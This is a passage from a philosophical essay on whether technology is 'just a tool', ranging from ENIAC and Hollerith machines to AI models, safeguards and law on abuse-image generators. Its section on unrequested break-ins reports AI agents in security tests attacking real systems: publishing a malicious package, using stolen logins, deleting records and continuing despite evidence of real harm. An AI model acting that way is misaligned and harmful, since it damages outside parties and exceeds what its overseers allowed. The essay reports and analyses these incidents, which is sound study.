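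A competitor could therefore have distributed identical software without the advertisements and escaped liability on this ground. This makes sense as a verdict on the companies rather than on the software, because the advertisements were evidence of what the companies wanted.

The most recent decision, in March 2026, concerned Cox, an internet provider. In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent Cox more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment against Cox because it had "neither induced its users' infringement" nor "provided a service tailored to infringement", according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

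Seven justices went further and held that these are the only two ways to show the necessary intent. Knowing that some customers will break the law is not enough. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but would have left room to hold a provider liable for aiding and abetting. Sotomayor objected that the majority's rule would let a provider serve, without liability, a customer who had said he wanted the connection for piracy.

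In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) accept this consequence. They say it applies equally to the power company and to a shop that sells network cables, and that any other line would be impossible to administer. Ochoa replies, in effect, that Cox isn't much like a shop, because an internet provider deals with its customers every month and can learn which accounts are causing trouble, whereas Sony had no further dealings with people who bought a Betamax.

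Ochoa has the stronger argument in this exchange, since a rule about customers who announce their plans would not be hard to apply. But he also thinks that losing internet access is too heavy a penalty for copying music, which is a better defence of the result than any argument about administering a rule. A notice identified an account rather than a person, so Cox might have had to disconnect a whole family or university hall of residence because of one resident's downloads.

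That defence depends on how small the harm is. The court that convicted Bruno Tesch relied on his knowledge of what the SS would do with Zyklon B. That knowledge would not have been enough if the court had required proof that he encouraged the killing or sold a product with few other uses. Few people would want that rule for a supplier of poison gas, and lawsuits against gun makers raise the question of how far the same rule should apply to weapons that are legal to sell.

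## Why computers do not fit the test

In June 1943 the United States Army hired the University of Pennsylvania to develop an electronic calculating machine, ENIAC. Gunners aimed using firing tables, which gave the right angle for a given distance, wind and temperature, and the Army couldn't calculate the tables fast enough. According to *The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961), an account from the Army laboratory that used the machine, a skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to work out a shell's 60-second flight, and ENIAC needed 30 seconds. The Army eventually paid about $487,000 for ENIAC.

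The engineers finished ENIAC too late for the war, and its first real job was a calculation for a different weapon. ENIAC began the work on 10 December 1945 for Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the atomic bombs. The program is still secret, according to the American Physical Society's article *December 1945*. *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*, by Haigh, Priestley and Rope, describes it as a greatly simplified model of how a hydrogen bomb might ignite. Seidel (1996), in *From Mars to Minerva*, calls ENIAC "a tool of Mars rather than Minerva" by design, referring to the Roman gods of war and wisdom.

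Origins can mislead us about any technology. Judged by origins alone, even a computer that prints a school's timetable would be a weapon. ENIAC's military purpose also helped to make it versatile. In an email that Lewis (2015) quoted on a mailing list for historians of computing, Thomas Haigh says that the trajectory problem shaped the machine from the start. The conditional branch, an instruction that makes the next step depend on the results so far, grew out of planning for that problem. Programmers now use conditional branches in almost everything they write.

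The range of ENIAC's uses is also inconclusive. Weik's list includes weather prediction, cosmic-ray studies and wind-tunnel design. Haigh says trajectory calculations took up only about 20 per cent of its time between 1949 and 1955, though many of its other problems concerned nuclear weapons. Those proportions reflect the Army's priorities, and another owner could have used the same machine only for weather forecasts.

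### One machine, any procedure

A flour mill grinds grain because of how its parts fit together, and we would have to rebuild it to make it do something else. A programmable computer has a small set of basic operations, such as adding two numbers, storing the result and checking whether a number is negative. A program lists the operations to perform, in order. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that a single machine of this kind could carry out any procedure that any other could, given the right instructions and enough memory. This property is called universality.

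Here is a very short program. It starts with x = 100 and y = 50.

1. Add y to x.
2. Subtract 10 from y.
3. If x is not negative, go back to step 1. Otherwise stop.

The machine stops after 13 rounds. Suppose x is the height in metres of a shell fired straight up from a 100-metre cliff at 50 metres per second. Gravity reduces the shell's upward velocity by about 10 metres per second every second, so the program gives a crude estimate of when the shell will reach the ground below. (A real firing table needs much shorter steps and has to allow for air resistance.) Now suppose x is the number of tonnes in a grain store. In the first week the store takes in 50 tonnes more than it sends out, and this difference falls by 10 tonnes every week. The same program shows that the grain will run out in the thirteenth week. Someone who watched only the operations could not tell whether the machine was calculating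 the height of a shell or the amount of grain in a store.

In his 1985 essay *What Is Computer Ethics?*, the philosopher James Moor calls this flexibility "logical malleability". He says that people can shape a computer to do any activity they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and connecting logical operations. He calls the computer "the nearest thing we have to a universal tool".

Real computers have limits. ENIAC could store only twenty ten-digit numbers, and at first its operators changed the program by resetting switches and cables, which could take weeks, including checking. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann reported that one planned bomb simulation would use 80 to 90 per cent of ENIAC's programming capacity. In 1948 engineers converted ENIAC to run coded instructions, which removed many of these restrictions. Universality also applies only to calculation, so a computer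 can't slice an onion without an attached blade. Within these limits, a computer's purpose depends mostly on its program.

This makes Miller's principle, which depends on whether anything else would reasonably justify an artefact's features, uninformative about computers. Adding, storing and comparing numbers have many other justifications, so an ordinary computer never meets the principle's third condition. That seems right for the hardware. But the result is the same for a computer used to pay pensions and an identical one used to pick missile targets, and most people want to know about the difference between those two.

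### From the machine to the program

We could judge the program instead of the computer. Moor's example is SABRE, a flight-booking service that American Airlines promoted to other users. Its programmers had biased it to sometimes suggest one of the airline's own flights when a better one was available. Braniff, a rival airline, sued, saying that this had contributed to its financial difficulties. The bias is hard to justify reasonably except as a way to favour American's flights, so this part of the program could meet Miller's conditions if we accept that unfairness to competitors is a moral matter.

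Moor adds that a programmer who wants to be fair still has to make choices, such as what order to list the flights in and how many to show at once. Alphabetical order would also benefit American, but it has an innocent justification, so it doesn't embody favouritism under Miller's principle, even if it sells more seats for American. More broadly, Moor argues that such choices become part of the program, where the people who run it may never notice them.

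Sometimes even the program is the wrong thing to judge. Haigh and colleagues describe a simulation that ENIAC ran for Los Alamos in spring 1948, which followed imaginary neutrons through the layers of an atomic bomb. Random numbers determined how far each neutron travelled before it hit something. The neutron might then bounce off, be absorbed by an atom, or split the atom and release up to four more neutrons. If the number of splits kept growing, a chain reaction was under way. This let the designers compare bomb designs without using up scarce uranium.

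This technique, the Monte Carlo method, began with nuclear weapons, but researchers soon used it for other things. Between 1948 and 1950, ENIAC also ran Monte Carlo simulations of nuclear power for the Argonne laboratory, according to Haigh's email. The method is about as general as arithmetic, and Summerscales (2023), in *Hitting the Jackpot*, says its applications in science and technology are now too many to count. Von Neumann had planned to keep the numbers describing a particular assembly of materials separate from the instructions. To find what was specific to bombs in this work, we have to look at the physical model and the data as well as the machine and the method.

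### The Hollerith machines

The machines that the American engineer Herman Hollerith invented for the 1890 census were simpler than ENIAC. A clerk punched holes in a card to record facts about a person, such as age, sex and occupation. The machines could then count the cards with a hole in a given place, and later models could also sort and print. They couldn't carry out just any procedure, but they could count almost anything that people could record on a card. Dehomag, a German subsidiary of the American company IBM, supplied them to the Nazi state, where railways, factories and statistical offices used them.

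The Nazi government held censuses in 1933 and 1939. The 1939 census included a supplementary form with a question on whether each of a person's four grandparents was Jewish. We could be judging several things when we judge the role of punched cards in persecution.

The standard punched-card machine counted holes, and it would have counted them the same way for a railway or a hospital, so its design can be explained without reference to persecution. ENIAC read its data from IBM cards, and until 1952 Los Alamos had no computing equipment of its own more sophisticated than IBM punched-card machines.

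The card layout is more revealing than the machine, because someone has to decide what a hole in each column means. A column for religion proves little, since democratic censuses have also asked about religion. A column for the religion of someone's grandparents would be much harder to justify in Germany in 1939, when officials were using it to decide whether that person counted as Jewish under the Nuremberg race laws. Such a layout is a small piece of design that comes closer than the machine to meeting Miller's conditions.

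The service contract affects how we should judge the supplier, even though the contract isn't an artefact. Dehomag leased its machines instead of selling them, and kept servicing them and supplying cards. Like an internet provider, it therefore had continuing chances to learn what its customers were doing.

Finally, we could judge the whole census system, including the laws that made people answer, the clerks who processed the forms and the officials who received the results. Heyndels discusses a broader meaning of "technology" that includes such combinations of people and equipment, which philosophers call sociotechnical systems. A system that officials use to find people for persecution has an evil purpose, even if every machine in it is ordinary. A defender of the neutrality thesis can accept this, as she can about the organisation of the death camps, so the Hollerith machine is a poor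 counterexample to the thesis.

Historians disagree about how much Hollerith punched-card machines contributed to the Holocaust. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman wrote that information technology was not available at the time. Leventhal corrected him in 1995, noting that the Nazis had Hollerith machines, which could help them keep track of people. He added that the extent of their use still needed detailed study. In 2001 the journalist Edwin Black argued in *IBM and the Holocaust* that the machines had been central to identifying and deporting Jews. Critics replied that the Nazis had other means, such as police registers of residents and membership lists of Jewish congregations. In the occupied Soviet Union, German units and their helpers shot more than a million Jews without needing punched cards to find them.

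Much of this dispute is about the difference between counting people and finding them. A census table showing that 3,000 Jews live in a district gives the police no addresses, though the total may help someone plan a deportation. So evidence that the machines tabulated a census doesn't show that they produced the lists for arrests. The tabulations could still have been important, even if other lists existed. On the critics' own view, the machines could have made parts of the work quicker and cheaper, in which case equipment with many harmless uses would have contributed to the harm.

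### Do many uses make a technology neutral?

David Morrow argues in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things* (2013) that a technology can make things worse by changing which actions are easy. He starts from an unusually precise version of the neutrality claim, in which an invention can have bad consequences on balance only if people have "vicious" preferences, meaning ones that deserve condemnation in themselves, or if its users act out of ignorance. Even the gas chambers could be neutral in this sense, since they depended on the vicious preferences of Hitler and his subordinates. To refute this claim, Morrow needs a case in which decent, well-informed people use an invention and the result is bad.

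His main example is industrial fishing equipment. Suppose ten boats share a fishery and each can take one extra haul. The numbers are invented.

| For one extra haul | Old equipment | New equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the fish | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of catching them | 12 | 4 |
| Future loss to the same boat | 1 | 1 |
| Result for that boat | −3 | +5 |
| Future loss to the other nine boats | 9 | 9 |
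| Result for all ten boats | −12 | −4 |

Nobody takes the extra haul with the old equipment, because it loses money. The new equipment lets each crew gain 5 by taking it, whatever the others do. But if all ten take it, each crew gains 5 from its own haul and loses 9 because of the others' hauls, ending up 4 worse off. This happens even though the crews' preferences haven't changed and none of them wants to ruin the fishery.

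Morrow thinks the same thing can happen to one person alone. Television made it easy to enjoy an evening at home, so people who give too much weight to immediate pleasure watch it instead of learning an instrument, which they would have valued more in the long run. He also mentions that the internet has made "saying immature, hurtful things to total strangers" emotionally easier. This is a good example of a machine with many uses making one bad use easier, though the people who write such things may well have vicious preferences.

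A defender of neutrality could say that refusing to make sacrifices for the common good is itself a vice. Morrow replies that morality doesn't require constant sacrifice, especially when one person's restraint would achieve almost nothing. He adds that these failings are so widespread that we should treat them as part of the conditions in which technology works. Blaming them for the harm would be like saying that the problem with a toxic insecticide is that humans are susceptible to it.

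In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher says he thinks a fisherman who understands the problem and overfishes anyway deserves some blame. He has a point, since in the example above a crew that held back would lose 5 and spare the others 9. But blaming the crew doesn't explain why the overfishing started when it did. The same people with the same faults left the extra fish alone until the new equipment arrived. Danaher also notes that technology can push people towards good behaviour, for instance by making it cheaper to monitor whether everyone is keeping an agreement.

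Even if an object's influence on behaviour doesn't count as a value in the object, Morrow shows that a technology can have many good uses and still do harm, and that the harm need not come from bad users.

### How a tool changes its user's situation

Morrow assumes that people's preferences stay the same while prices change. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek thinks a technology can change more than prices. In a passage Miller quotes, Verbeek writes that a gun "constitutes the person holding the gun as a potential gunman" and turns the opponent into a potential victim. When someone shoots another person, Verbeek attributes the agency to the gun and the person together, though he doesn't deny that people are responsible.

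Miller objects that this kind of analysis relies on subjective experience, and people experience the same technology differently, as he and Geoffrey Canada did with their guns. He asks whose experience should count, and how people who have never held a gun could check the claim. These are fair questions if Verbeek is describing how it feels to carry a gun. But Verbeek's claim is easier to defend if it is read, like Klenk's account of affordances, as being about what people can do to one another.

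If the test is about what a technology equips its owner to do, it reveals little about computers in general, because owning a computer doesn't equip someone for any one particular act. It reveals more about a computer or tabulator that someone has set up for a task. An official with a machine-sorted file on people's ancestry can use it to select people by ancestry, and the people in the file are open to selection in a way they weren't before.

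Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist and well-known critic of his field, rejected the idea of a general-purpose tool. The rigidity that lets a hammer drive nails also makes it useless as a rope. It is less obvious how such a limit could apply to computers, given Turing's result. In *Computer power and human reason*, Weizenbaum (1976) says that people move tools out of their original contexts, and that the tools may then create new problems which lead to further inventions. In *Computers, Tools, And Human Reason* (1991), a chapter in the anthology *Communication in History*, he adds that people also learn from tools, using them to build their picture of the world.

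Weizenbaum and Turing can both be right, because universality is about which calculations a machine can perform and doesn't imply that the machine helps equally with everything people do. A computer makes it far cheaper to keep records on a million people, but it does much less to help a social worker get to know one of them. An organisation that buys computers therefore has a reason to do more of its work through records, even if nobody has decided that records are better. So Morrow's point about costs applies even to a machine that can run any program.

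### Charged in both directions

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that technology is never neutral, even when it looks neutral, because people design it with some values and uses in mind. In OEB's *On Good and Evil* (2023), an essay for an education conference, he compares a ball that nobody is pushing with a ball that two people are pushing equally hard from opposite sides. Both stay still, but the second will roll as soon as one person pushes harder. He thinks technology is always like the second ball. He calls it "double-charged", meaning that it tends towards both good and evil, though the two tendencies may be far from equal. A coffee maker is charged mostly towards good, and a bayonet mostly towards evil.

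Floridi distinguishes the way a technology is charged from dual use. Calling nuclear power dual-use means only that it has civilian and military applications. A supporter of nuclear weapons may think both are good on balance, while a critic may think both are bad. So we can't tell which way a technology is charged from the number of uses it has.

He then says that digital technologies, AI included, are "like a Swiss Army knife, not like a bayonet", with the good much stronger than the evil. This is harder to accept about all digital technologies, which include both hospital records and programs for stealing passwords. He limits the claim to technologies that are "properly designed", but a critic could say that the dangerous ones are dangerous because their designers didn't meet that condition. Comparing the charges would also require a common measure, and Heyndels doubts that there is one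 for values. We can still rank a coffee maker above a bayonet without a precise scale, but "digital technology" is too broad for even a rough ranking.

Floridi's account is more useful for individual designs. Like Galliott, he mentions guns that fire only for a verified user. Because designers can shift the balance in this way, he thinks they share responsibility for it and can't leave everything to users.

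### What a defender of neutrality can still say

A defender of the "just a tool" argument can agree that computers change what people can do and how easily they can do it, but say that these are effects of having computers, not values built into them. She can also argue from what a tool's uses have in common, which is a stronger argument than counting them. Rifles are used for hunting, sport and police work, but all these uses depend on firing a bullet. The only thing a computer's uses share is calculation, which isn't good or bad in itself. On this argument, the computer is neutral because its makers left its function open.

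I think she is right about an ordinary processor, but wrong if she concludes that it favours nothing. The essay from Simon Fraser University accepts that a gun works equally well for police and robbers, but calls this a very restricted view of guns, because a society with many guns differs from one with few. Similarly, a computer may favour neither of two programs but still make both more attractive than doing the job without a computer.

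Her argument also doesn't cover all hardware. Miller points out that some graphics cards have circuits built for particular calculations, and that certain visual effects are impossible without them. The more closely engineers fit a chip to one task, the more the chip's own function matters.

The defence also does not cover the things people usually want to defend. A computer does nothing useful without a program, and someone who answers a complaint about a biased booking program by saying that computers have many uses is defending the computer rather than the program. The defence works only where we can separate the machine from what it has been set up to do. That was easy with ENIAC, whose early operators set up a program by plugging in cables, but it is much harder with an AI model, because nobody wrote its behaviour out as a list of instructions.

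## Why AI models are harder still to classify

Someone who suspects a flight-booking program of favouring one airline can read its code to check. Reading the code of a language model, the kind of AI system that answers questions in ordinary text, reveals much less. The code is fairly short and mostly describes how to multiply and add long lists of numbers. The model's behaviour depends on these numbers, which developers call weights. A large model can have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and no programmer chooses them one by one.

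### Abilities nobody specified

Developers set the weights by training. They start with random numbers and give the model text that stops partway through. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model predicts text well. Developers then train it further by rewarding results they want, such as following an instruction or fixing software.

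Predicting text is a broad objective because almost any knowledge helps with it. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI reported that its model GPT-2 could translate French into English, though not well. The result surprised the company's researchers, who had removed non-English pages from the training text. Their filter had missed about 10 megabytes of French, and the model had learned from that.

The originally intended function of such a model therefore doesn't help much in classifying it. The model was trained to predict the next word, but nobody pays for a large model just to predict words. Its makers would probably say they want it to help people with whatever they ask. Unless they add exceptions, that purpose covers a request for a nerve agent as well as one for a soup recipe. It is too general to connect the model with any particular value, whereas a sea dike's function connects the dike with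 safety.

European legislators faced the same problem. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, classifies many systems by their "intended purpose", the use the supplier has in mind. Software for choosing between job applicants, for example, counts as high-risk. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no separate category for models without a particular purpose. The final Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other products.

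This definition is based on what a model can do instead of what it is for. Like the American test for video recorders, it counts possible uses, including ones nobody wants. It is also hard to apply, because there is no agreed way to count tasks. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested a simpler test. A model probably qualifies if its developers used more than 10²³ calculations to train it and it can generate language, images or video. A model trained with just as many calculations that can only transcribe speech would not qualify.

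Neither the definition nor the shortcut separates good tasks from bad ones. Writing a lullaby and planning a burglary are distinct tasks, so a model that can do both is more general than one that can only write lullabies.

### One model under two names

A complete list of a model's abilities, made on the day its training ended, would soon be out of date. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems. An OpenAI model's accuracy on them rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent without any change to its weights. Developers extend a model's uses further by connecting it to a web browser or letting it run programs.

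They can also restrict it. On 9 November 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as "the same underlying model". Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work on security or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. In June, Anthropic (2026) had called the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5 "two configurations" of one model.

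According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, when the safeguards flag a query, an older and less capable model answers it in most applications. Opus 4.8 answers cybersecurity queries and Opus 5 answers biology queries. On other subjects, Fable and Mythos perform similarly. In one test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 per cent.

The safeguards can also change after release. Anthropic changed those on an earlier version, Fable 5, because they were flagging too many harmless biology questions. A student's question about bacteria could therefore go to a weaker model one week and to Fable the next.

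The range-of-uses test gives different results for the weights, for Fable and for Mythos, so we have to know which one we are judging. It helps to describe a technology at the level the decision is about, as with reactors and warheads.

| Decision | What to judge |
|---|---|
| Should a school let its teachers use Fable? | Fable with its safeguards |
| Should a hospital's security team get Mythos? | Mythos in the hands of that team |
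| How carefully should Anthropic guard the weights against theft? | The weights alone, because a thief might get them without the safeguards |
| Should a company let anyone download a model's weights? | The weights and whatever people could do by altering them |

Fable's safeguards are no reassurance to someone worried about theft. Mythos's ability to help with a cyberattack is only a weak objection to a teacher using Fable, as long as the safeguards work.

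### From medicines to poisons

A general system can also become one specialised for harm. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes how this happened at an American drug company. The company's software proposed new molecules and predicted how they would behave in the body. It normally favoured molecules that might treat a disease and marked down those likely to be toxic. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers made the software favour toxicity instead.

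In less than six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX, and many others were new. The researchers made none of them, so the toxicity of the new ones is only predicted. Making and using such a substance would be a separate and difficult task. The researchers admitted that this kind of misuse had not occurred to them in all their years of designing drugs.

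A drug company has an excellent reason to predict toxicity, since it needs to avoid harming patients. The original software is therefore justified under Miller's principle, which asks whether anything else reasonably justifies an artefact's features. The altered version is harder to justify. Its users had a respectable reason, which was to warn other scientists, and a laboratory that develops antidotes might have one too. But few people need software that looks for new poisons, and the altered version does little else.

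The SS's Zyklon B was also a legitimate product with a small change, the removal of an irritant. Software is easier to change in this way because anyone who has it can copy it first and keep the original. The planners at Auschwitz lost a morgue when they turned it into a gas chamber, but the drug company could go back to looking for medicines the next morning.

We can therefore judge the two versions separately, by their histories and uses. But the ease of the change also counts against the original, at least when its owner decides who may have a copy. If a few hours' work can turn a useful program into a dangerous one, a recipient can realistically make the dangerous version.

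### AI tools made for sexual abuse images

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* treats some altered models as objects that nobody should have, using the "made or adapted" test from offensive weapons law. Under the section, it is an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The section had not yet come into force in July 2026.

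A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which is broad enough to cover a file of model weights. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, a law firm's guide, says the offence is aimed partly at models optimised to produce abuse images. An ordinary image generator is not obviously "made or adapted" for this purpose just because a determined user could misuse it, but a copy that someone has trained on abuse images to produce more of them has been adapted for it.

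Since 29 June 2026, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it a crime to make or supply tools for creating fake intimate images of real people, with a maximum sentence of three years. A defendant is guilty if a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would think he was making or supplying such a tool, so a developer who sells an app for undressing people in photographs can't escape conviction by saying he thought of it as an art project.

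The section does not punish people merely for possessing the tool. It also gives makers and suppliers a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to stop people using it without the consent of the person shown. There is no equivalent defence for a tool that makes child abuse images, though there are defences for investigators and for people who had no reason to suspect what they had. This difference matches the tools' lawful uses. A tool that makes nude images can have a lawful use because adults can consent to such images, but children can't consent, and apart from investigation it is hard to think of any acceptable use for a generator of abuse images.

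The EU's AI Act has prohibited AI-generated child abuse material and sexual images of people who have not consented since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The wording, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers both putting systems that generate this material on the market and using them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

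Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reported in May that the provisional deal would ban both apps built for nudification and systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and the detection of abuse as examples of such measures.

This part of the rule matters for systems like Grok, which answers questions, writes programs and draws all sorts of pictures, so a ban on systems designed for undressing people might not have applied to it. A supplier can now break EU law because of what it failed to prevent, whereas in the Grokster case a failure to filter would not have been enough on its own to make the companies liable.

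Design and adaptation are therefore enough to classify a purpose-built "nudifier", which lawyers can treat much like a knuckleduster. For a general model, the test under EU law is whether the supplier took reasonable precautions against a particular misuse, rather than what the model is for. Investigators can find out whether the supplier took those precautions.

### Break-ins that nobody asked for

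AI agents can do harm that nobody requested, whereas someone who wants an abuse image has to ask for one. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little or no supervision. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems.

The models were doing capture-the-flag challenges, in which they had to break into a fictional target and find a secret piece of text. They were told that they had no internet access, but they did, because an outside company had made a mistake in setting up the exercises. Their instructions didn't specify which systems they were allowed to attack. The models were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, which is normal for such tests.

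Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried and failed to find a way to pay for a number, then found a free email service that worked. Fifteen real systems installed the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get into the company's database. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the company had been installing packages automatically to check them for malware.

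The other incidents went differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, by Axios's account, and broke into outside systems. It stopped when it realised that they were real.
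- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

The research model may have stopped by chance. When Anthropic reran the episode from intermediate points, the model usually continued the attack.

Anthropic at first said that the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they thought they were in a simulation, but it later decided that this was too generous. In one experiment, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it mostly continued, and gave up only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls the behaviour reckless, and calls the reasoning behind it "biased reasoning" because the model interpreted evidence in ways that let it carry on. But it found no sign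 that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

Anthropic thinks the four incidents would not have happened without the accidental internet connection, but the connection is only part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which testers gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in that test too.

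### Whether "tool" still fits

A defender of the "just a tool" argument can point out that somebody did ask for an attack, though only on a fictional machine, and can describe the break-ins as accidents with dangerous equipment. A guided missile is still a tool when it locks onto the wrong aircraft, even though nobody chose that target.

She is right that harm nobody chose is nothing new. The break-ins still differ from most accidents with tools, because Mythos 5 dealt with a series of obstacles its users had not foreseen, over runs that lasted between about 10 and 34 hours in the four incidents. The users set the goal, and the model worked out how to pursue it. The X user who defended Grok was right that a pen doesn't decide what gets written, but that makes a pen a poor comparison for a system that works out how to pursue a goal.

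A working dog is a closer comparison, and it doesn't require us to believe that AI models have feelings. A farmer uses a sheepdog for a purpose, so we can reasonably say it serves him as a tool. But if the dog bites a walker, the neighbours will ask about its temperament and training as well as what the farmer told it to do.

Anthropic's tests suggest that AI models differ in something like temperament. The company gave several models a simulated exercise that they could complete only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. The exercise was the same, so the difference presumably came from the models. These figures may not predict behaviour in real life, because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were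 simulated.

In another test, researchers trained a version of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat on its training tasks. They then gave it and eight ordinary models a simulated exercise in which the only way to succeed was to attack Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The ordinary models never attacked it, but the version trained to cheat did so in 38 per cent of runs. Training the model to cheat seems to have made it more willing to carry out the attack too.

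An AI agent can still be called a tool, since people deploy it for their own ends. But the "just a tool" argument rests on the premise that moral judgement applies only to what people do with an object. If two agents behave differently when given the same task, judging only what people did with them leaves out that difference.

### Can a model hold moral values?

When we talk about a person's values, we mean something close to a tendency to behave well or badly. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, argue that AI can carry a richer set of values than simpler artefacts, because hammers and pencils don't respond to their surroundings. If we ask whether an AI system is compassionate, we are asking about a "standing disposition", or what it would do in many different circumstances. We can't ask much of this kind about a car, beyond whether its designers were considerate.

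Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, use a similar idea against Pitt. On his definition of a value as an endorsement, a bridge can't have one, because it doesn't prefer anything or make any decisions. Their argument accepts this about bridges and continues:

1. An artificial agent ranks the available options and acts to bring about the outcome it ranks highest.
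2. Its designers can make that ranking follow a moral value, such as honesty.
3. If the agent then reliably chooses as that value requires, the value is embodied in the agent.

They don't count everything that happens to behave well. A cash machine displays an honest balance only because its programmers told it to. Borrowing a distinction from James Moor, they say the machine has no internal representation of honesty to guide it.

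Swoboda and Lauwaert take their evidence from experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who in 2023 tested AI agents on 134 text-based adventure games. The player reads about each situation and chooses from a list of actions. Pan and colleagues labelled the games for 13 categories of harm, including killing, stealing, deception and betrayal. Swoboda and Lauwaert compare agents with and without a moral component.

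One agent learned by trial and error which choices earned points. Its moral component was an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on ordinary people's judgements of right and wrong. The model scored each action for immorality, and the agent lowered its estimate of the action's value accordingly. In one scene, a villain is pointing a rifle at the player. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent values shooting him at 10 and grabbing the rifle at 7. If the penalty is 6 for shooting and 1 for grabbing, the totals are 4 and 6, so the agent grabs the rifle.

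With the conscience, this agent behaved better in ten categories and worse in three: deception, betrayal and trespassing. The other agent, OpenAI's GPT-4, had only a written instruction as its moral component, telling it to be kind, not to lie or steal, and so on. With that instruction, it improved in twelve categories and did slightly worse in deception. GPT-4 behaved best when it was also told not to care about winning achievements in the game.

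The results show that designers can change how an agent ranks its options, but not that either agent "reliably" did the right thing, since both were worse in at least one category. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that the conscience allowed deception because its training examples didn't clearly mark white lies as wrong, but they couldn't check this because they had no access to the data.

GPT-4 is also a weak counterexample to the claim that technology is neutral, because its weights were the same with and without the moral instruction. A defender of neutrality can say that the person who wrote the instruction supplied the ethics, as a driver supplies the direction of a car. The opposite instruction might have made the model act immorally. The artificial conscience is a better counterexample because the designers built it into the agent.

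Elsewhere in the paper, Swoboda and Lauwaert say that a technology isn't neutral if its design gives us good reason to expect results in line with a value. A well-made cash machine easily meets that condition. If predictable good results are enough, the argument doesn't need agents that make decisions, and a sea dike would support it just as well. If an internal representation is necessary, the games are weak evidence, because they measure only how the agents behaved.

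### Refusing harmful requests

Developers commonly train models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. On van de Poel and Kroes's account, an artefact embodies a value if its designers gave it properties that serve the value, and did so for that reason. Refusal training can meet both conditions, so a model can embody a value through its training, as a speed bump does through its shape. But the training has to work. A model that refuses a question and then answers a slightly reworded version is more like the badly built pacemaker in van de Poel and Kroes's example, which doesn't embody the value of saving lives.

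The company may have wanted only to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. But that commercial reason depends on the moral one, since the publicity would be bad because helping people make weapons is harmful. It is therefore not a separate justification that would stop the refusals from meeting Miller's principle.

Refusal training gives a model a narrow value. A model that won't explain how to make a poison may still be reckless when trying to finish some other task. When a separate filter does the blocking, as with Fable's safeguards, the value belongs to the whole service and not necessarily to the weights, which Fable shares with Mythos.

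A defender of neutrality can compare a refusal to the safety catch on a pistol, which prevents some accidents without making the pistol care about anyone. That is a fair reason not to read kindness into a refusal, but critics of neutrality don't claim that a sea dike cares about anyone either. The comparison helps the defender only if she keeps Pitt's definition, under which a value requires an endorsement. She then has to say whether an AI agent can endorse an outcome. Gabriel and Ghazavi say that whether such systems really have goals and intentions is heavily disputed, and they don't try to settle it.

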